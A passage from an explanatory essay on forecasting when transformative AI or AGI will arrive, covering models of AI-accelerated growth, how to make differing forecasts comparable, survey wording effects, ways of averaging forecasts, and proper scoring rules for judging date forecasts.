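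They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But systems that crossed the easy stretch must have gained less ability than their horizons suggest, so the early part of the trend is a poor basis for forecasting. Current systems have horizons far beyond thirty minutes, where the relation is closer to a straight line. No one knows whether it stays straight from 16 hours to 160. Systems would reach the required horizon sooner if the relation flattened again, and later if it steepened.

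### When AI speeds up its own development

The calculations based on compute and task length require a separate forecast of growth. But if AI systems do more of the research, growth depends on what they have already achieved. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) examine an extreme form of this feedback, in which progress becomes infinitely fast after a finite time.

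Their model has three parts:

- Improvements arrive one at a time, after random waits.
- Each improvement multiplies the current capability $A$ by $1+h$.
- The arrival rate of improvements is proportional to $A^{\varepsilon}$.

If $\varepsilon$ is positive, every improvement shortens the average wait for the next. In the main illustration, each improvement doubles capability, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.39, a value from a working paper by Chan and colleagues. Each average wait is then 76% as long as the one before. The waits add up to

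$$\frac{4.5}{1-2^{-0.39}} = 19 \text{ months}$$

on average, even though there are infinitely many of them. Li and colleagues call the end of this period the explosion time. Infinite capability is impossible, so a real system would leave the model's range before then, and it might meet a definition of transformative AI long before or not at all.

Without randomness, the same growth law gives a single date. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Adding randomness replaces the single date with a distribution of explosion times, whose width depends on the size of the improvements.

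| Gain from each improvement | Mean explosion time | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

Li and colleagues say that these numbers illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts of AI development. Nobody can observe the size of an "improvement" directly, and the model leaves out limits on compute and data.

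In their model, even a forecaster who knows every parameter exactly never gets more precise, relative to the time remaining, as the explosion approaches. If each improvement doubles capability, the 90% range at the start runs from about half the mean remaining time to 1.7 times the mean. By the time the next doubling is expected to take only one month, the mean remaining time is 4.2 months, with a range from 2.1 to 7.1. The range has shrunk in months but is just as wide in proportion to the mean, because each improvement speeds up everything after it by the same factor, so the rest of the process is always a scaled-down copy of the whole.

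In the same example, a government that wants a 95% chance of finishing a twelve-month preparation programme before the explosion has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The example begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95% chance.

Nobody knows $\varepsilon$, and this uncertainty affects the late dates more. If values just above zero are possible, the chance that the explosion takes longer than $t$ falls only in proportion to $1/t$. The mean waiting time is then infinite, even for a forecaster who is certain that an explosion will come. Under one illustrative prior from Li and colleagues, if an explosion comes at all, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten.

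The finite date depends on feedback being instantaneous. Li and colleagues also studied a version in which each advance helps research only after a fixed delay, such as the time needed to train and deploy a new system. Any delay removes the explosion, but growth still accelerates. With a three-month delay and similar parameters, the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months, so a forecaster could still expect transformative AI soon if it requires only a finite level of capability.

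## Comparing forecasts with different windows and definitions

Forecasts of AI come in many forms. A calculation from compute may end in a median year, Davidson's prior gives a chance of AGI by 2036, and a panel may give a date that applies only if AGI arrives at all. To compare such forecasts, a reader has to turn them into probabilities of the same event by the same dates:

1. Fix the event. Write down what each forecaster would count as arrival, including any requirements about cost, physical work or actual use.
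2. Remove conditions. If one forecaster assumes that nobody will slow AI down, adjust for the chance that somebody does.
3. Put both forecasts on one set of dates, filling any gaps with an explicit model.
4. Compare the probabilities at each date, not just the medians.

### A worked comparison

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for AGI is 2050, apparently 16 years later than Alexander's median.

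The forecasts concern different events. The institute's AGI has to be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. (A footnote to the same article gives a higher standard, "top human performance".) The experts were forecasting when more than half of the institute's panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

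The panel's date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, and the year 2050 applies only if it does. To remove the condition, multiply the conditional probabilities by 80%:

| Date | Chance of agreed AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

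Assuming a constant hazard rate between 2050 and 2065, the unconditional chance reaches 50% around 2057, seven years later than the headline date.

This is only an approximation, because the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three experts give agreed AGI before 2100 a chance of 60%, 80% and 95%, and their conditional chances for 2050 are 50%, 20% and 90%. The product of the medians, 80% and 50%, is 40%. But the experts' unconditional chances for 2050 are 30%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 30%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

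If the hazard rate is constant between the known points, the panel's chance is about 13% by 2034 and 32% by 2045, compared with Alexander's 50% and 75%. Removing the condition widens the gap between the medians from 16 years to 23. The different definitions could explain the whole gap only if AI that can do 90% of knowledge work arrives about 23 years before most of the panel agrees that its own standard has been met.

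A reader can sometimes show that two people disagree without matching their definitions exactly. If one event can't happen without another, it can't be more likely than the other to happen by any given date. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 was for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher level of skill than the panel's 90th-percentile standard. But he gave it a 76% chance by January 2037, while the panel's figures imply 20% by 2039. The difference in required skill makes this gap harder to explain. Only a long delay before such AI becomes affordable, goes on sale or convinces the panel could reconcile the two forecasts.

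### Conditions about the world

The panel's condition is easy to remove because agreed AGI by 2050 is impossible if there is none before 2100. Most conditions also require a forecast for the case in which they fail:

$$P(A) = P(A\mid C)\,P(C) + P(A\mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C).$$

Here $A$ is arrival by some date and $C$ is the condition. Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Zvi thinks companies or governments might act together to cause one. Suppose the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 20%. The unconditional chance is then $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 50%, so arrival in 2027 would be "likely" only under the condition.

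AI Impacts also asks the researchers it surveys to assume that science continues without major disruption. A forecaster who thinks a war over chip factories could delay AI by decades should therefore expect a later date than the survey's, even if they agree with every answer.

### Changing the window

Converting a ten-year forecast into a forty-year one requires a model of how the hazard rate changes. If the hazard rate is constant and the chance of arrival in ten years is 10%, each decade has a 90% chance of passing without arrival if there has been no arrival before it, so the chance of arrival within forty years is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. After 90 years without success, the time-invariant rule also gives 10% in ten years, but it gives $40/130$, or 31%, in forty.

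These answers are close because the hazard rate falls slowly after such a long record. The next table adds a model in which the rate doubles every decade, which could happen if each advance helped researchers make the next.

| Chance in ten years | In forty years, constant hazard | In forty years, time-invariant rule | In forty years, hazard doubling every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 31% | 79% |
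| 30% | 76% | 63% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 94% | 80% | over 99.9% |

Two people who both give transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten years may therefore disagree greatly about its chance of arriving in the next forty.

Shortening the window causes a similar problem. Suppose someone in 2026 gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 and no other forecast. The implied chance by 2030 is 11% with a constant hazard, 14% under the time-invariant rule and 5% if the hazard doubles every decade. A government planning for the next four years would therefore learn little from the 2050 forecast alone.

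Interpolating between two known points is much safer than extrapolating. Alexander gives 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A straight line between those points gives 64% by 2040, and a constant hazard rate gives 66%. Forecasters can spare readers most of the guesswork by giving probabilities for several dates, particularly one within the next few years.

### How much the definition matters

Current forecasts for events that people loosely call "AGI", or treat as steps towards it, have medians about 70 years apart.

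The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about general AI. The easier one requires a single system to pass several tests, including learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one also requires the system to assemble a model car from instructions, so it depends partly on robotics. In late July 2026, the community forecast August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

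The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this milestone as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The engineers might still be useful at that point, and the AI need not be able to choose research directions or do any other job. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

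AI Impacts asks about a far broader event, machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the results of the latest AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents, who had all published at leading AI venues, answered in December 2024. They gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2098.

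| Event | Forecasters | Date of even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | mid-2028 |
| "Weakly general" AI | about 1,800 people on Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system, including a robotics test | about 1,900 people on Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander | 2034 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
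| Most of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists | expert panel, spring 2026 | about 2057 |
| Machines able to take over every occupation | the same AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The rows differ in their forecasters as well as their events, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of definitions. The survey answers also predate nearly two years of progress. Portfolio notes that only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. Those companies' staff might well have given earlier dates.

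Changes within one survey are easier to interpret than differences between surveys. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for AI that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that all five groups of experts it reviews had moved to earlier dates. This is good evidence that opinion has shifted, even for a reader who doesn't trust any of the dates.

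Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different answers. In the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could do fully remotely in 2023. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively.

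### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some people think AGI already exists, which makes it even harder to know what a forecast of its arrival means. In his Forethought essay, Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the best current systems should count as AGI. He sets the bar a bit higher but agrees the matter is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from below, but once inside they can't say exactly when they entered it.

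According to a Bloomberg article republished in Greek by Insider.gr, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era. In early October, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% of the researchers thought such a system already existed, another 24% expected one within two years, and 4% thought it was impossible.

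The poll is small, and its percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. It still shows why forecasts for "AGI" have become hard to use. Two researchers can agree about everything current systems can do and disagree only about whether "a wide range" of tasks is wide enough to count as AGI. One then says that AGI has arrived and the other that it is five years away, although they may expect the same systems in 2031.

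Asking about something observable avoids most of this. Ord uses the point when AI dramatically changes civilization, such as by making half of all people permanently unemployable. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about agreement among its panelists is also easy to settle by counting their votes. But the answer partly depends on how experts will use a word, and they may change their standard as systems improve.

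Forecasts of what a panel will say can also be misread as probabilities of the outcomes themselves. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI in 2030, then presented the average answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Critics objected, as the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses, and the institute corrected its wording. An average answer of 23% could mean that every panelist is sure 23% of the panel will choose the scenario, and so sees no chance that most of the panel will. It could also mean that every panelist sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it.

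### How wording changes the answer

People give different forecasts for the same event depending on how they are asked. AI Impacts tests this by randomly assigning respondents to one of two versions of a question. Some name the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while others give the probability that it happens within fixed periods, such as 10 and 20 years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve of probability over time, but answers for fixed periods tend to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the wording while keeping the same definition can move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

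That is more than the five-year fall in AI Impacts' date between 2023 and 2024. The fall is still evidence of a change in opinion if both rounds used the same mixture of wordings. A fall of that size would be much weaker evidence if one survey asked for years and the other asked for probabilities.

The difference between tasks and occupations is far larger. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), the dates for a 10% and a 50% chance were 2027 and 2047 for every task, and 2037 and 2116 for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to take over every occupation. The chance for occupations should therefore be at least as high as the chance for tasks at every date.

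Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the question about occupations requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asks when occupations will be fully automatable, and tells respondents to think about what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. They also answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before the one about all occupations, which may have brought specific obstacles to mind. The survey paper says it isn't clear why the gap is so large.

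AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers for tasks with those for occupations. If the hazard rate is constant between the known points, the 2023 answers for occupations imply about a 16% chance by 2047. Averaging this with the 50% for tasks gives 33%. Averaging is reasonable if both questions are imperfect ways of measuring the same belief, and it prevents people from quoting only the date they like. But the average may not match any respondent's view, and it doesn't remove the contradiction between the two sets of answers.

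### Insensitivity to the window

People can also give nearly the same probability for windows of very different lengths. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested this during a forecasting tournament in the early 2010s. They asked some forecasters whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months, and others whether it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave average probabilities of 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

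If the ordinary forecasters' 40% for three months was right, their 41% for six months implies that a government that survived the first three months had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. With a constant hazard rate, the six-month figure would have been 64%. The superforecasters' 15% for three months implies 28% for six months on the same assumption, so their 24% was much closer. Their two figures could even have been fully consistent, if they thought a government that survived the first few months would be safer afterwards.

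Many surveys about AI ask about only one period, so readers can't tell whether respondents took its length into account. A person who gives transformative AI a 10% chance in ten years might give almost the same answer for twenty. If someone then converts the ten-year answer into a forty-year forecast, the result depends on a window the person may hardly have considered. An interviewer can check for this by asking about both periods and working out the chance for the years in between. Someone who answers 10% for ten years and 12% for forty has implied that, if transformative AI doesn't arrive in the first decade, the chance that it arrives in the next thirty years is only about 2%. They may want to revise one of their answers once they see this.

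### Splitting an event into parts

Describing the same event in more detail can make it seem more probable. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published experiments on this effect, which they called unpacking. They asked Stanford students to estimate the probability of different causes of death for a person chosen at random from those who die in the United States each year. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately.

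The categories together covered the same deaths as the whole, so their sums should have matched its figures. Tversky and Koehler argued that people judge a description by the evidence it brings to mind, and that naming a possibility makes them think of evidence they would otherwise overlook.

For AI, the direction of the effect depends on which outcome the interviewer splits into separate causes. Listing larger training runs, new algorithms and AI-led research as separate routes to transformative AI will probably raise the estimate, while listing wars, regulation and chip shortages as separate causes of delay will probably lower it. Neither list proves that the original estimate was wrong, though it may remind the forecaster of something important they forgot. But two forecasts aren't comparable if one came after a list of routes and the other after a list of obstacles.

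A forecaster who splits arrival into steps that must all happen multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Ten steps with a 60% chance each, given success at the earlier steps, have a combined chance of only 0.6%. At 80% each, the combined chance is 11%. Slightly underestimating every step can therefore make the result far too low. Someone who uses this method should also estimate the whole event directly, and look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

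### What a named year can mean

In conversation, people often state a timeline without giving a probability. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong from April 2026, discusses what "two years" might mean. Its writer at first took it to mean the average wait, which is undefined if AGI might never arrive. The speaker might instead mean the average over the cases in which AGI does arrive, or the median, which the post considers the most common meaning. A commenter usually thinks of the mode, and some speakers may have no particular measure in mind.

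The next table shows how much this matters for someone with "a two-year timeline". Every row assumes a constant hazard rate, and the second row also assumes a 20% chance that transformative AI never arrives.

| What "two years" means | Chance of arrival within two years | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The median | 50% | 97% |
| The average wait, if AGI ever arrives | 51% | 79% |
| The earliest date worth taking seriously, with a 10% chance by then | 10% | 41% |
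| The date by which arrival is 90% likely | 90% | over 99.9% |

The first two people agree almost exactly about the next two years, but the second is much less sure about the next ten. The table omits the mode because, with a constant hazard rate, the most likely arrival date is always the present.

Ord remarks in his Forethought essay that academics who name a year may hope people will read it as a median, but most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He also thinks some disputes are about emphasis. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, another says it will more likely take ten or twenty, and both statements are true under Ord's own distribution.

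A forecast with no year at all is worse. In *Superforecasting*, which a reader quotes on Astral Codex Ten, Tetlock and Dan Gardner observe that forecasters often rely on a time frame that they and their audience take for granted. Years later, nobody remembers it clearly, and they argue about whether the event was due that year or that decade.

### Averaging several forecasts

After putting several forecasts on the same dates, a reader can combine them by averaging the probabilities that forecasters give to each date, or by averaging the dates at which forecasters reach each probability. The two methods can give very different results.

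Suppose one expert is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2029 or 2030, and another is certain it will arrive in 2059 or 2060. Averaging their probabilities gives each of those periods a 50% chance, but averaging their dates puts all the probability on 2044 and 2045, years in which both experts are certain it won't arrive.

Real forecasts overlap more than this. The medians of 4, 13 and 40 years from 2023 are out of date, and according to Ord, Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. They are still a good example because the three distributions had similar shapes, stretched by different amounts. The table simplifies each forecast to a constant hazard rate and combines the three with equal weights.

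| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 1.3 years | 11.5 years | 73 years | 25% |
| Average the dates | 2.9 years | 19 years | 63 years | 14% |
| Average the logarithms of the waits | 1.9 years | 12.8 years | 42 years | 20% |

Averaging the dates gives a later median than averaging the logarithms of the waits, because Erdil's 40 years pulls the average up more. On a log scale, 40 years is as far above 13 as about 4 years is below it. Choosing between the two methods is another choice of base measure.

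The methods also treat disagreement differently. Averaging the dates makes the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile equal to the average of the experts' own distances. If the experts' forecasts move further apart but each expert stays as confident as before, the combined range gets no wider. Averaging the probabilities does widen the range, because it treats each expert as possibly right.

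Averaging probabilities is the better choice when experts have different theories, such as when one expects AI to speed up its own development and another doesn't. Averaging dates makes more sense when they share a theory and differ only through small errors in estimating the same quantity. But the dates for a given percentile can't be averaged if an expert gives "never" too much probability. For example, someone who puts 20% on "never" has no 90th percentile date to average.

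For its surveys, AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers and averages the probabilities. The average doesn't show whether the respondents agree. An average of 50% by 2047 could come from a thousand people who all say 50%, or from five hundred who are sure the event will happen by then and five hundred who are sure it won't. AI Impacts therefore recommends plotting the range that contains the middle half of individual forecasts around the summary curve.

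## Scoring forecasts once the date is known

If transformative AI arrives, anyone who has kept the old forecasts can find out whose were best. Counting how many came true rewards vague forecasts. "Some time this century" is correct if the date falls in any of the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, while "2029 or 2030" is correct in only two of them.

One could instead ask everyone for their most likely year and count how often they are right. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call this the zero-one score in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. It ignores the rest of the distribution, so Kokotajlo, whose most likely year in early 2026 was 2028, would get the same score as someone who was certain of 2028, whichever year transformative AI arrived.

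Another idea is to score a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with the question of whether a fair die will land on 6. An honest forecaster says 17%, which scores 0.17 if the die lands on 6 and 0.83 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.72. Someone who says 5% scores 0.8 on average.

### Proper scoring rules

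A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score, calculated from their own beliefs, by reporting those beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other report gets a worse expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed such rules into a general method during the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

The log score is simple and strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome, or of the density $f(T)$ if the outcome is an exact date. Higher scores are better.

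To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes that the event will happen in year $i$ with probability $q_i$, but reports $p_i$. The average gain from reporting $p$ instead of $q$ is

$$\sum_i q_i \ln p_i - \sum_i q_i \ln q_i = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \le \sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i q_i = 0.$$

The inequality holds because $\ln x$ is never more than $x-1$, and equals it only when $x=1$. Any report that differs from the forecaster's beliefs therefore lowers their average score. In the die example, the honest 17% gets an average log score of −0.45, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%.

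Gneiting and Raftery found that improper scores can badly distort real forecasts. They took about 16,000 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of weather models. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread between the runs suggested. They multiplied the spread by different factors and checked which factor got the best average score. The best factor was 2.41 with the log score, but 0.05 with an improper score equal to the forecast's density at the outcome. To do well on the improper score, a forecaster would have had to claim near-certainty about air pressure two days ahead.

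### Three scores for dates

The Brier score applies to a yes-or-no question, such as whether transformative AI has arrived by a fixed date $t$. If a forecast gave this a probability of $F(t)$, the score is

$$\left(F(t)-o\right)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event has happened by $t$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. (Gneiting and Raftery's version also adds the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles the score, and reverses the sign.) A forecaster who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects an average score of $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$, which is lowest when $p=q$.

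The result can depend heavily on the choice of date. Suppose hypotheses A and B from earlier are two forecasts, and transformative AI arrives in mid-2045. A is flat over 2027 to 2036, and B is flat over 2027 to 2126.

| Has it arrived by the end of | Answer | A's probability | B's probability | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030? | no | 40% | 4% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 2040? | no | 100% | 14% | 1 | 0.02 |
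| 2050? | yes | 100% | 24% | 0 | 0.58 |
| 2100? | yes | 100% | 74% | 0 | 0.07 |

A gets the worst possible score for 2040 and a perfect score for 2050, because it gave a 100% probability that transformative AI would have arrived by each date.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids picking a date by adding up the Brier scores for all of them:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{t\ge T\}\right)^2dt.$$

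The term $\mathbf{1}\{t\ge T\}$ is 0 before the arrival date $T$ and 1 from then on. The CRPS is in years, and lower is better. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, their CRPS is the number of years they miss by, so the score can compare a single date with a full distribution. For example, if transformative AI arrives in mid-2030, a forecast of only "mid-2035" scores 5.

The interval score is for forecasters who give only a range. If someone says that the event has a $1-\alpha$ chance of falling between $l$ and $u$, with equal chances of falling on either side, their score is

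$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-T)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,T-u).$$

Lower scores are again better. The first term is the width of the range, and the others are penalties for an event that falls outside it. For an 80% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each year by which the event falls outside the range adds as much to the score as ten years of width.

Gneiting and Raftery tested this score on 100,000 simulated forecasts from each of three methods. All three gave 95% intervals that contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals, which averaged 3.79 units wide, scored 10.64. Another method had the best score, 9.55 (lower is better), although its intervals averaged 4.00 units. The narrowest intervals had a lower average width because they shrank to a point when the outcome was hardest to predict, so some of that method's misses were large.

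The interval score also works on published forecasts. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and Kokotajlo's from early 2026 ran from about 1 to 25. They forecast different events, but suppose each happens 14 years after its forecast. Ord then scores 97 and Kokotajlo 24. Ord gets the better (lower) score only if the wait is longer than about 32 years.

### When the scores disagree

The next table gives the scores of A and B for two arrival dates. The interval score uses their 80% intervals, which run from 1 to 9 years after the start of 2027 for A and from 10 to 90 years after it for B.

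| Score | A, arrival in mid-2030 | B, arrival in mid-2030 | A, arrival in mid-2045 | B, arrival in mid-2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −2.30 | −4.61 | minus infinity | −4.61 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 1.06 | 29.96 | 11.8 | 18.3 |
| 80% interval score (lower is better) | 8 | 145 | 103 | 80 |

If the date is mid-2030, A scores better than B on the log score, the interval score and the CRPS. If the date is mid-2045, B scores better on the log score and the interval score, but A still scores better on the CRPS, even though A gave that date zero probability.

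The log score and the CRPS rank A and B differently because the log score depends only on the density at the actual date, where A's density was zero. The CRPS also rewards probability placed near the actual date. A's dates were between 8.5 and 18.5 years too early, while most of B's probability was on dates several decades too late.

*Scoring Rules*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference with two forecasts of the number of goals in a football match. Both gave the actual result the same probability, so their log scores are equal. One has a worse CRPS because it also gave a lot of probability to results far from the actual one. For dates, the difference in CRPS can be very large. Suppose two forecasters each put 10% on 2030, and the event happens in the middle of that year. One divided the remaining 90% between 2029 and 2031, and the other spread it over the 2090s. Both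 get a log score of −2.30, but their CRPS values are 0.36 and 51.

Researchers disagree about whether a near miss should score better than a distant one. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability right around the true value matters when judging a scientist's conclusions. He also proved that, under certain conditions, every proper score that depends only on the density at the outcome is a version of the log score. Atmospheric scientists have argued that near misses should score better, and have proposed scores that reward them.

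For transformative AI, the choice depends on why someone is scoring the forecasts. A government that planned for 2032 would be far better prepared in 2030 than one that planned for 2090, so nearness matters to anyone who used the forecasts to plan. The log score is better for deciding which theory of AI progress to believe, because the difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. For arrival in mid-2030, A's lead of 2.30 is the logarithm of the 10 to 1 Bayes factor found earlier.

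A's better CRPS for mid-2045 also depends on counting dates long after the arrival. Nearly all of B's 18.3 comes from dates after the arrival, when B still gave a substantial chance that transformative AI had not arrived. If the scorer counts only dates up to the end of 2050, B scores 3.6 and A still scores 11.8. A comes out ahead only if the scorer counts past about 2069. Gneiting and Raftery's general form of the score allows some dates to have more weight than others, and it stays proper if the scorer fixes the weights in advance.

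The CRPS requires a cutoff for any forecast that gives "never" a positive probability. If a forecaster put 5% on "never" and the event happens, every later year adds $0.05^2$ to their CRPS, so it grows without limit. The log score is minus infinity if the forecaster gave the actual date zero density, and no later score can offset that. The cautious version of A, with 95% on 2027 to 2036, could spread its other 5% over the next 90 years. Its log score would then be −2.35 instead of −2.30 for mid-2030, and −7.50 instead of minus infinity for mid-2045.

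Transformative AI will also arrive at most once, so each forecast of its date gets only one score, and the worse forecast may score better by chance. If B is right, B's CRPS would average 16.7 and A's 43.7, but A would still have a 10% chance of the better log score, a 16% chance of the better interval score and a 23% chance of the better CRPS.

### Changing the scale

The CRPS, like entropy, depends on whether the scorer measures time in years or in the logarithm of years, but the difference between two log scores doesn't. Changing from $T$ to $\ln T$ multiplies every density by $T$, which adds the same $\ln T$ to each forecaster's log score. For arrival in mid-2030, 3.5 years after the start of 2027, A's score rises from −2.30 to −1.05 and B's from −4.61 to −3.35, so A still leads by 2.30.

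The next table shows what happens to the CRPS if the scorer measures waits from the start of 2027.

| Arrival | A, in years | B, in years | A, in log years | B, in log years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2030 | 1.06 | 29.96 | 0.25 | 1.92 |
| Mid-2045 | 11.8 | 18.3 | 1.12 | 0.56 |

For an arrival in mid-2045, the log scale reverses the ranking because it penalizes B much less for the decades after 2045 than a scale that counts every year equally. Someone who uses the CRPS to compare forecasts of arrival dates should therefore say which scale they used, and ideally choose it before the event.

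A CRPS in months is twelve times as large as the same one in years, so the choice of units matters when averaging scores over several questions. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, propose a scale-invariant version of the CRPS. They also distinguish between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality. A proper score gives a forecaster no reason to misreport, but the forecaster with the best score doesn't necessarily know the most.

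### Scoring against a baseline

A log score of −2.30 means little by itself, because it could be excellent for a date in the next century and poor for a date in the next year. Comparing the forecast with a baseline makes the number easier to interpret. On Metaculus, the baseline is a flat distribution over the dates that the question allows. If $f_0$ is its density, the score for a question about a date is

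$$100\times\frac{\ln f(T)-\ln f_0(T)}{2}.$$

A score of zero means the forecast did no better than the baseline. Metaculus chose the 2 so that such questions have about the same average score as yes-or-no questions, on which a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100.

Suppose a question allows dates from 2027 to 2126. B then matches the baseline and always scores 0. If transformative AI arrives in mid-2030, A had ten times the baseline density and scores +115. If it arrives in mid-2045, A scores −230, the worst possible score. Metaculus prevents scores of minus infinity by adding a small constant to every forecast's density, equal to 1% of the baseline density when the question has fixed limits at both ends. If the baseline is right, A's average score is about −196.

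Metaculus describes this flat prior as impartial and fairly easy to beat, but it has the same difficulties as the flat priors discussed earlier. If the question had allowed 200 years instead of 100, arrival in mid-2030 would have earned A +150 and B +35. With a baseline that was log-flat between 1 and 100 years from the start of 2027, A would have earned +24 and B −91. A leads by 115 points in every case, so the baseline doesn't affect who wins, but it does determine whether B looks better or worse than chance.

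Subtracting a baseline is safe, but dividing by the baseline's score can make a proper rule improper. Weather forecasters often do this to get a "skill score", which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does as well as the baseline. With the Brier score, it is

$$1-\frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}}.$$

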